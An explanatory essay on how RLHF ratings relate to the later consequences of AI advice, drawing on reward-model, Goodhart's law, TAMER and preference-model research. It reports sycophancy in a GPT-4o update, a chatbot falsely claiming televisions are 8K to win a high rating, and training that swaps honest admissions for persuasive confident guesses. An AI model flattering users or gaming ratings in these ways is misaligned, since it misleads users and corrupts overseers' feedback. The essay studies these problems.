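# Can a rater's foresight replace observed long-term consequences?

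## What does a rating of an AI response measure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models trained to continue text. Such a model can supply many facts but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Meta model that completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn the model into an assistant through further training, based partly on people's judgements of its responses. A rater scores a single response or chooses between two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that uses these judgements to change the model.

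Raters judge a response right after reading it, but much of its value shows only later, once somebody has acted on it. A tax tip, for example, may save money or lead to a penalty the following spring. People disagree about whether the immediate rating can stand in for these delayed consequences. Raters can think ahead, and they can mark down bad medical advice without having been harmed by it. Whether that foresight is enough depends on what the rating measures, which depends partly on how raters give it and what developers do with it.

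### From a rating to a change in behaviour

The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first train the assistant on example questions with good answers, so that it replies to a user instead of continuing the user's text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new response. Finally, the assistant generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

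Raters mostly compare two responses instead of giving each a mark, because people use number scales inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The reward model still has to give every response a number of its own, r. A standard formula, which appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), links those numbers to the choices:

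P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predicted chances fit raters' choices. If 73 in every 100 raters prefer a certain kind of answer, the model ends up scoring that kind about one point higher, whatever the raters' reasons.

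Raters' reasons for preferring a response are lost before training. Lambert describes forms on which raters show how strongly they prefer one response, using a scale of five or eight grades, and notes that developers have reduced the eight-grade answers to a win or loss before training. A rater who rejects a response because they foresee a disaster then supplies the same data as one who dislikes its tone. Developers can also gather new ratings on the updated assistant and use them to refine the reward model.

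In a conversation of several turns, raters normally judge only the reply to the last message. Some projects collect a preference at every turn and continue the conversation from the preferred reply. Either way, raters usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on its advice outside the chat.

The rater may be a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or a paid worker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses. AI models now supply many ratings too, although Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers it important and understudied whether the rater is the person who wrote the question. In a remark relayed by the newsletter Interconnects, he suggests that sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, probably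 results when one person does both. The choice of rater also matters for delayed consequences, because a user may find out after rating how the advice worked out, while a paid worker almost never does.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and some other tasks, developers can use a program to check the answer and reward the model when it is correct. Most everyday advice can't be checked this way, so training for it still depends mainly on the rater's opinion.

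### One television, three readings

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with a shopping example. A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and asks a chatbot which of three sets has it. The chatbot has the product data and the shopper does not. It replies that sets A and C both qualify. The shopper is pleased, rates the chat highly and orders set A. When it arrives, the shopper finds that it is not 8K, and neither were the other two sets. A truthful answer would have left the shopper without a television and perhaps a little annoyed, but they would have kept their money.

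Suppose the shopper rated the answer 4 out of 5. The shopper may have been pleased that it was quick and friendly and ended a tedious search. In that case, the rating reflects the conversation and has little to do with the television.

The rating of 4 may instead be a forecast. In that case, the shopper believed the chatbot, pictured the set on the wall, and rated how well the purchase would probably turn out. The forecast was wrong because the chatbot had made a false claim, but the shopper reasoned sensibly from that claim.

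The shopper may instead have looked ahead but given later effects too little weight. Perhaps the shopper half suspected a mistake and knew how miserable it is to return a television, but gave more weight to the relief of having finished. Judging what counts as too little requires a standard, since people may reasonably care less about next year than about today. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation, with later rewards discounted at a set rate. By that standard, a rating is short-sighted when it discounts later rewards more steeply than the user's utility does.

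Some simple arithmetic shows why the score cannot separate these readings. Write the rating as

rating = pleasure now + w × expected later value

where w is the weight that the rater gives to later effects. The numbers below are invented.

| Reading | Pleasure now | w | Expected later value | Rating | Rating if the shopper knew the set was not 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
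| Full forecast | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Short-sighted forecast | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

One equation with three unknowns has many solutions, and more ratings of the same kind do not narrow them down. Asking for a choice between two responses does not help either, because the choice mixes the same ingredients. The last column points to a test that would help: keep the response fixed, change what the rater knows about the outcome, and see how far the rating moves. (The column assumes that the later value drops to zero and that the truth leaves the shopper's pleasure intact, which is generous.)

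The same mixture also occurs outside shopping. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on training AI agents, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) split reward into an instantaneous part and an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. They concede that in practice a single score may combine both.

Instructions to raters often don't specify which quality to rate. Many ask about "helpfulness", and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. An annotator who always takes it to mean informative will give consistent answers when asked again, so consistency does not show which quality an annotator had in mind.

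They also suggest that some ratings may not reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever is salient. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from rating data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They do not claim that this problem affects every rating, and they expect preferences to be real enough where one response is clearly better. In the television example, one answer is clearly better to anyone with the product data, but the false answer looks better to the shopper.

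### What training does to the score

Developers train AI systems on ratings, which makes an imperfect match between ratings and outcomes a more serious problem than it would be if developers only read the ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A rating may track outcomes well in ordinary cases, but a system trained to get high ratings will also find cases where the rating is high for some other reason, and training then makes those cases common. For example, a chatbot can raise its ratings either by finding shoppers the right television or by describing the wrong one attractively.

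Goodhart's law began with his observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for the same effect in reward models in 2023. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), as they optimised a system harder against a reward model, the system's score kept rising while its true performance peaked and then fell. They measured "true" performance with another, fixed reward model that stood in for human judges. The result is therefore good evidence that two scores can diverge when a system is optimised against one of them, but weaker evidence about how much real users lose.

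The decline is not inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, but can become harmful when the errors dominate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise construct an example of over-optimisation in which very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. The effect of optimising for ratings therefore depends heavily on how often responses delight people while being badly wrong.

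In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Small trials before the release had looked good because users liked the model.

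OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) added that the company was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Neither statement establishes why users rated flattering responses highly. They may have found the flattery pleasant, or they may have sincerely expected the encouragement to do them good.

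### Better foresight or observed outcomes

On one view, a rating is already a forecast, and ratings go wrong when the forecasting is poor. The shopper's 4 was wrong because the shopper lacked the product data. With that data, more time, or an AI system that checks the chatbot's claims, a rater could give a better rating without waiting for the product to arrive.

Farquhar and colleagues develop a method of this kind, though for agents that act over many steps rather than for chat ratings. An overseer scores each action by how useful it looks for the future, and the training ignores what actually happens afterward. They exclude outcomes deliberately, because an agent rewarded for outcomes can learn a long scheme that produces a good-looking result by means no human understands. The overseer's forecast can involve any amount of work, and they mention prediction markets and entire research projects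 as ways to produce one.

The paper acknowledges that scoring actions by foresight can miss good ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by foresight could not have seen how good it was. The method also gives no protection against a single response that misleads the rater, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example.

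Liang and colleagues take the opposing view that some consequences have to be observed. They argue that the usefulness of advice often depends on what the user does next and what then happens, so it is not a property of the text. A forecast made after reading the response rests on beliefs that the response helped to form, so training on such forecasts favours responses that make people too optimistic. They would ask for the rating after the rater has seen an outcome, so the shopper in the television story would rate the chat after opening the box. The researchers tested the idea with simulated outcomes, because exposing real people to real losses is impractical and hard to defend.

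The two views are compatible in the television case. A rater with the product data would mark the false answer down immediately, and the shopper would do so a week later. The views differ on consequences that the product data can't show, such as whether the shopper will still be happy with the television in a year. A defender of foresight can say that raters learn such patterns from past cases and apply them to new responses, but someone had to observe the consequences in those past cases first.

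Some ratings fall in between. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind work, places ways of scoring an action along a spectrum. Scores that draw on simulations of what would follow if the overseer took over, or if the AI carried on by itself, lie towards the outcome end. The paper conjectures that safety falls steadily as scores move in that direction, and leaves a fuller test to future work. The simulated purchases of Liang and colleagues also fall somewhere in between, because a model forecasts the outcome and the rater then judges the advice as if that outcome had happened.

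## Do ratings already contain a forecast of later effects?

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, thinks raters should consider an action's later effects. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes what he considers the simplest plausible way to get a well-behaved AI. People, perhaps with AI help, rate a model's actions by whether they expect to like the results, and the model is then trained to favour the actions they rated highly. This is called approval feedback. Such a rater would mark down a bad tax tip today because they foresee the penalty next spring.

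Christiano concedes that people find consequences hard to judge, and that a response can please a rater and still do harm. His preferred remedies include better tools for raters and feedback that combines human and AI work. But his sketch describes how raters ought to judge, and whether they judge that way is an empirical question. Researchers who trained simple robots and game-playing programs studied this question well before chatbots became common.

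### TAMER and the trainer who thinks ahead

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) built a system in which a person watches a program play Tetris and sends it positive or negative signals. The program learns to predict the signal the person would give for each possible move, then plays the move with the highest predicted signal. By its third game, it cleared about 66 lines on average. Some self-taught programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

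Reinforcement learning normally aims at the total reward over time:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only r₀ counts. Designers who write the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9, because the benefits of many actions come late.

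Knox and Stone set the discount factor, which determines how much later signals count, to 0. They assumed that a trainer's signal for a move already accounts for the move's long-term effects. For example, a Tetris move that leaves a gap under a block does no harm at first, but a trainer who foresees the trouble can punish it immediately. A program that also added up all the later signals would count the same trouble twice.

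Learning from a trainer's ratings also had a practical advantage, as Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A program that learns from the game's own score has to work out which of many earlier moves contributed to a late result. When an attentive trainer judges each move within seconds, the program only has to learn to predict what the trainer would say about a move.

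### What happened when the discount factor changed

TAMER assumed that trainers look ahead but did not test this assumption. Knox and Stone (2014) later examined the choice of the discount factor γ directly in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and found that every earlier project of this kind had discounted the future unusually steeply. Even a project with γ = 0.99 did so, because its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its value.

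Knox and Stone suspected that praise was the reason. In two of their earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle and collect an average of 0.5 points per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points. Reaching the goal ends the session and stops the praise, so a robot that values future praise may avoid the goal its trainer wants it to reach. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

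The first test used a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and records of the signals that 19 people had given while training it. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 sets of signals produced the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. However, these people had trained a system that used γ = 0 and may have adapted their signals to it. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, and each person's robot used the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 sets of signals gave net praise for at least one loop through the maze.

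These failures are weak evidence that trainers look ahead. We would expect them if trainers' signals already accounted for later effects, but we would also expect them if trainers had no foresight and simply gave more praise than criticism.

The next experiment removed the penalty for finishing. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start, and rewards continued to count across the restart. The robots now learned about equally well at every γ below 1, and the highest share of full successes came at 0.99. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone presented this as the first successful learning from human reward that gave substantial weight to future rewards.

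The far-sighted robots also learned more than a single route. Among those trained successfully at γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from each of ten cells off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of 19 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A robot that adds up future signals can learn where the goal is, while one that looks only at the next signal can learn which move its trainer likes in each cell. The far-sighted robots may also have visited more of the maze in training, which could explain part of the difference. A version that mostly updated its estimates for nearby cells, as programs in larger problems usually must, did much worse.

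Trainers therefore used the same two keys, one for reward and one for punishment, both to judge single moves and to signal progress towards a goal. They also adapted to the robot they were training. One trainer, working at γ = 0.9, reported that the robot responded little to reward and that only punishment worked. How far a signal accounts for later effects may thus depend on the learner as well as the trainer, and these experiments did not measure it separately.

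### Three models of a preference

A direct test needs models that predict different choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes three. In each, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, such as two routes across a map, and tends to prefer the one with the better score. The models differ only in how they calculate that score.

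Two quantities are needed. V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible decisions would collect from situation s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the total if the next action is a and the best decisions follow it. The scores are then:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

regret = the sum, over all actions taken, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

Partial return counts only the rewards collected within the stretch. Regret here means how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones, not a user's later wish that they hadn't followed a response, so lower is better. Change in expected return adds the rewards collected to the improvement in expected future rewards between the start and end of the stretch. The forecast is V*(end), the total reward expected after the stretch if the best decisions are made from then on, and partial return leaves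 it out.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for each coin and gains 50 points at its destination. It starts 5 moves away, so its starting position is worth 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes 3 moves in the wrong direction and picks up 2 coins. Path B goes 3 moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
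| Moves still to go | 8 | 2 |
| Value of the end position | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Partial return favours A by 2 points, so under the formula that links scores to choices, about 88 per cent of people should prefer A. The other two models favour B by 4 points, so only about 2 per cent should prefer A. Someone who picks A has counted the coins without considering where each option ends.

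When outcomes involve no chance, regret and change in expected return always rank paths the same way, because one is the negative of the other. The rankings can differ when chance affects the outcome. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show this with a gamble in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages 0.5, so it is the better decision. Its regret is 0 whether it wins or loses, but its change in expected return is 10.5 after a win and −10.5 after a loss. A rater who follows the regret model therefore approves of a sensible bet that failed, while one who follows change in expected return marks it down. The regret model comes closest to pure foresight, whereas change in expected return mixes foresight with a known result.

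Both forecasting models use V*, the value assuming the best possible decisions from then on. This is a strong assumption, because someone who receives good advice may carry it out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related model, by Marklund and Van Roy, that does not make this assumption.

### People who knew the map

Knox and colleagues tested the models on human preferences. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes for a van on a 10-by-10 grid. The grid had coins, roadblocks, a destination worth 50 dollars and sheep that cost 50 dollars to hit. The final dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

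The researchers scored each model by how much probability it gave to the choices people made. Random guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, where lower is better. These scores correspond to a typical probability for the actual choice of 50 per cent under guessing, about 54 per cent under partial return and about 57 per cent under the regret model. The regret model predicted the choices best, but both models left much of what drove individual choices unexplained.

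A second result bears more directly on foresight. When the researchers compared pairs of routes with the same difference in partial return, people's preferences still depended on where each route ended. Preferences rose with the improvement in the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This correlation should not have appeared if people had only added up coins and costs. Because nothing on this map happened by chance, the study can't show whether people's preferences followed the regret model or the change in expected return.

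The choice of model also affected what a program learned from the preferences. With little data, programs that assumed regret learned near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed partial return. With plenty of data, both kinds did well, though the regret version usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return version, which drove worse than a van moving at random without that batch.

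How far this carries over to chatbots depends on what the subjects knew. The researchers had taught them the rules and the value in dollars of everything on the map. The subjects had driven the van themselves, including twice on the map used in the test. The researchers then discarded the data of anyone who did badly on a comprehension quiz or preferred hitting a sheep to missing it. What remained were the judgements of people who had everything they needed for a forecast and had shown that they understood it. (The forecasts still took some effort, since the map made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find.)

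Chatbot users often lack the information they would need to foresee consequences. The television shopper, for example, had no product data. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model relies on people recognising good decisions, and that this assumption will hold less well where people lack expertise. Their study is good evidence that people account for future consequences in their ratings when they can see them, but it did not measure how often chatbot raters can. Later attempts to train or instruct people to follow a chosen model also started from similarly simple worlds.

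### Long answers and words of caution

Ratings of real chatbots seem to reflect less foresight. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each prompt, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated different responses to the same prompt.

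With other features of the text held constant, a response one standard deviation longer than its rivals received an estimated 5.56 more points. The same increase in cautious phrases and caveats added 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.14.

These figures may mean that raters reward what they can see and ignore what will matter later. For example, a warning that a tax tip applies only to the self-employed could save someone a penalty, yet such phrases add almost nothing to ratings.

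But a count of cautious phrases may be a poor measure of caution. Participants also rated how safe their preferred response was, and the phrases had almost no relation to those ratings either (−0.01 on a standardised scale). A response can be safe without any caveat, and many caveats are boilerplate. The preferred responses scored an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, higher than for any of the other six qualities in the survey. If few responses were likely to cause harm, even a careful forecaster had little reason to rate a response higher for its warnings.

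Raters may use a response's length to forecast its later effects. Chen and colleagues draw on the lens model, a theory that people use visible cues to judge qualities they can't observe directly. Participants saw longer responses as more factual and informative. The median response had only 57 words, so some of the extra length probably carried useful information. A rater who expects a fuller answer to serve them better next week is making a forecast, though word count is a crude basis for one.

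Another comparison supports the idea that raters respond to more than surface features. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who considered a quality important also rewarded it more. They found no link on average when they measured the qualities by counting words and similar features, but a clear link when they used other participants' impressions of each AI model. However, AI models that did well on one quality in these impressions tended to do well on all of them, which makes the qualities hard to tell apart.

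None of this establishes that raters had later effects in mind. Calling an answer "informative" can be a first impression as easily as a prediction, and PRISM doesn't record what happened to people who used the answers. The length result is therefore better evidence that raters relied on poor cues than that they didn't forecast. To learn more, researchers would need independent checks of accuracy and harm, which they could compare with ratings of equally long responses.

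Poor cues become damaging once training begins, because of Goodhart's law. An assistant can produce longer answers far more easily than better ones, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models trained to imitate human judgements also score longer answers higher.

### Why a single response can't settle it

The van test is hard to apply to the huge stores of preference data that chatbot developers hold, because most of the comparisons involve one prompt and two responses. Each "path" is therefore a single step long.

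With one step, partial return is just the reward for the response, r. The discount factor γ affects only later rewards, and there are none, so it drops out of the formula. Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow partial return, even unlimited one-step data isn't enough to determine γ. Yet which response is best can depend on γ. A clarifying question may please a user less than an instant answer but lead to a better conversation. Whether an assistant should ask it depends on how much weight γ gives to later turns.

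The regret of a single response is V*(prompt) − Q*(prompt, response). When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, V*(prompt) cancels, leaving only the difference in Q*. The formula that links scores to choices is then the same under both models, except that one uses r and the other uses Q*.

As with the shopper's rating, we therefore can't tell present pleasure apart from expected later value using the data. If response B scores 2 points higher than A, it may be 2 points more pleasant to read, with no difference later, or raters may find it 1 point less pleasant but expect it to turn out 3 points better.

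If raters compared longer stretches of conversation that were equally pleasant but left the user in different positions, their choices could distinguish between the models, as choices between the van's routes did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, developers do not yet widely use preferences over several turns in training.

How to interpret chatbot training still depends on whether ratings reflect partial return or regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that developers usually treat each response as a complete task, which effectively sets γ to 0 even when a conversation continues. If ratings reflect partial return, this ignores everything that happens in later turns. Under the regret model, the learned number is the advantage of a response, Q* − V*, rather than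 a reward, and it already includes the later turns. Choosing the response with the highest advantage is then the right policy, and γ = 0 is appropriate, as Knox and Stone had assumed for Tetris.

The same analysis helps explain why methods built on partial return work well even though people don't seem to follow it. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. If a system treats advantages as rewards and adds them up over time, the highest total it can reach is therefore 0, which it gets by taking the best action at every step, whatever the value of γ. However, learned advantages contain errors. If some are above 0, repeating a loop of those actions can appear to increase the total forever, and the system may circle like the robot that never reached the water.

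So far, Q* has meant the true value of a response, but a rater can supply only a belief about that value. The shopper believed that set A was an 8K television, so the false answer seemed to have a high advantage. Training with γ = 0 would not correct this mistake, because it leaves out all later rewards.

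## When is a forecast as good as the observed outcome?

A rating can miss a response's later value for several reasons, and the rater can't help all of them. Let V be the value a response turns out to have, and R its rating on the same scale. Two forecasts help to explain the gap between them. The full forecast is the average value to expect given everything knowable at rating time. The rater's best forecast is the average value to expect given only what this rater knows. The gap then splits exactly:

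V − R = (V − full forecast) + (full forecast − rater's best forecast) + (rater's best forecast − R)

These parts are, in order, chance, missing information and misjudgement. Misjudgement covers anything that makes the rating differ from the rater's best forecast, such as reasoning poorly, giving too little weight to later effects, or enjoying a friendly tone.

Suppose an assistant advises a user to claim a tax deduction for a home office. The claim saves the user 400 dollars if the tax office accepts it and costs 600 dollars if the tax office rejects it. An adviser who knew the law and the user's circumstances would put the chance of acceptance at 70 per cent, which makes the advice worth 0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 600 = 100 dollars on average. The rater doesn't know that the user is an employee, and that fact makes rejection more likely. Given what the rater does know, 90 per cent would be a reasonable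 estimate, and the advice would be worth 300 dollars on average. The rater likes the assistant's confident tone and gives a rating equivalent to 350 dollars. The tax office then rejects the claim.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −600 − 100 | −700 |
| Missing information | 100 − 300 | −200 |
| Misjudgement | 300 − 350 | −50 |
| Total | −600 − 350 | −950 |

Most of this gap is chance, which no rater could have removed. The chance part is −700 here, and would have been +300 if the tax office had accepted the claim. The two cases cancel when weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 700 = 0. The chance part always averages to zero, because the full forecast is by definition the average of the possible outcomes. If some kind of response did predictably better than its full forecast, that pattern would be knowable, and the forecast would already include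 it.

The view that ratings suffer only from limited foresight therefore holds if developers can remove missing information and misjudgement. The rating would then equal the full forecast, and waiting for the tax office's decision would add only noise. (The noise cancels over many possible futures, but a given year supplies only one. If the government abolishes the deduction in December, thousands of sensible tips fail together. An assistant trained on that year's outcomes would learn that they were bad advice.)

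Errors from missing information can also average to zero, but only across cases that the rater can't tell apart. A forecast of a 90 per cent chance of acceptance may be right on average for a mix of employees and self-employed people. If the assistant starts giving the tip mostly to employees, whose chance is lower, the same forecast becomes too high.

### Why a forecast can teach more than an outcome

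Ratings are calibrated when, for each rating r, the responses that receive it later realise an average value V equal to r. A useful forecast must also separate good responses from bad ones. A rater who gave every response the same score, equal to the average V across all responses, would be calibrated but would not separate them.

A forecast that does both can be a better training signal than the outcome itself. Suppose one piece of advice succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent. Each outcome is only a success or a failure, so telling them apart takes many cases. With the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of outcomes needed for each piece of advice is

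n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

Now suppose raters estimate the chance of success directly, and their estimates centre on the truth with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the same calculation, developers need about 63 ratings for each piece of advice, without having to wait for the results. But if the weaker advice reads better and raters overestimate its chance of success by 6 points, more ratings only make developers more confident in the wrong answer, whereas observed outcomes would eventually correct them.

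The same trade-off appears in knowledge distillation, where developers train one AI model on the predictions of another, the teacher. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that a teacher's probabilities vary less than all-or-nothing labels, and that the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) makes a similar argument and adds that the teacher may be biased. By this reasoning, developers who reduce graded preferences to a win or a loss lose some of the advantage of using forecasts.

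Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives an example from board games. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. The player then reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. If the player learns only from the result, they will conclude that the unfamiliar position is good, whereas learning from the forecast would lead them to conclude, correctly, that it is probably bad, because it led to a position that usually loses.

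Sutton also tested the idea on a simulated random walk along a row of seven positions, in which programs predicted which end the walk would finish at. Each program trained repeatedly on a set of ten walks, and Sutton averaged the results over 100 sets. Programs that adjusted each prediction towards the next one came closer to the true probabilities than programs that adjusted it towards the final result, because the next prediction was less affected by luck later in the walk.

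### Picking the highest-rated response

Training favours highly rated responses, and a response can rate highly because it is good or because the rater overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth nothing. On average, the highest estimate is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error above zero with three options, and about two with 30.

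Responses do differ in value, so consider a case in which both value and error vary. Let V and the rating error be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rating is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated response scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Its expected value is lower:

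average V given R = R × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of error) = R / 2

The winning response is therefore worth only about 1.77. A calibrated rater would halve every score and be right on average, even about the winner. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of the options.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but calibration can change it when raters make larger errors about some kinds of response than others. Suppose the variance of their errors is 0.25 for recipes and 3 for investment tips. A calibrated rater would multiply raw scores by 0.8 for recipes and 0.25 for tips. A recipe with a raw score of 2 would then get 1.6, while a tip with a raw score of 4 would get 1, so the recipe would rank higher.

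Choosing the top-rated response without correction still helps. A random response is worth 0 on average, the top-rated one 1.77, and the truly best one 2.51. Choosing from 10,000 responses raises the top rating to about 5.45 and the value of that response to about 2.72. The rating then overstates the value by more, but the chosen response is still better than one chosen from the smaller pool.

This result depends on the errors following a bell curve, because selecting harder can do harm when huge errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same set-up in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They find that when the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. For errors with more extreme values, they suggest as a rough guide that selecting fewer than the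 top 49 per cent is risky even with a correlation of 0.9, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

### When training changes the responses

Training selects from a fixed set of responses, but it also changes which responses the assistant produces. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes regressional Goodhart, in which selection picks up errors in the measure, from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Calibration deals well with regressional Goodhart, as the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues, because a rater who has seen many inflated scores learns to discount them. It offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, because the rater has no track record with responses that were previously rare or absent. The essay also points out that Bayesian corrections are not automatically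 calibrated, and halving worked in the example because the variances were known.

Suppose raters can't tell sound answers, worth 5, from persuasive mistakes, worth −5, and give both 4.5. If 95 per cent of these responses are sound, their average value is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5, so the rating is calibrated. At first, the assistant admits when it can't answer a question and gets a 2. A confident guess would get 4.5, so training replaces the admissions with guesses. Once persuasive mistakes make up 40 per cent of the responses rated 4.5, the average value of those responses is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.

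The raters are as careful as before, but their rating of 4.5 now overstates the value by 3.5 points. The errors caused by missing information averaged to zero only for the old mixture of responses. This can happen without the assistant deliberately influencing raters, though such influence could make the overstatement worse.

### What medicine asks of a substitute

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that counts deaths can take many years, so they would like to use a substitute they can measure sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference in the true outcome, which correlation between the two does not guarantee.

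His main condition is that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. For ratings, we can treat two versions of an assistant as the two treatments:

P(V | R, version) = P(V | R)

Prentice's condition requires that a response rated 4.5 have the same likely outcomes whichever version wrote it. The rating must also carry some information about V. Calibration requires only that ratings be right on average over a given mixture of responses. The persuasive mistakes violate Prentice's condition because a rating of 4.5 corresponded to a V of 4.5 under the old version and 1 under the new one.

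Sutton describes a comparable failure in the board game. Suppose a player usually loses from the bad position but always wins after reaching it from the unfamiliar position. The forecast for the bad position is then too pessimistic for a player who arrives that way, because the chance of winning depends on how the player got there.

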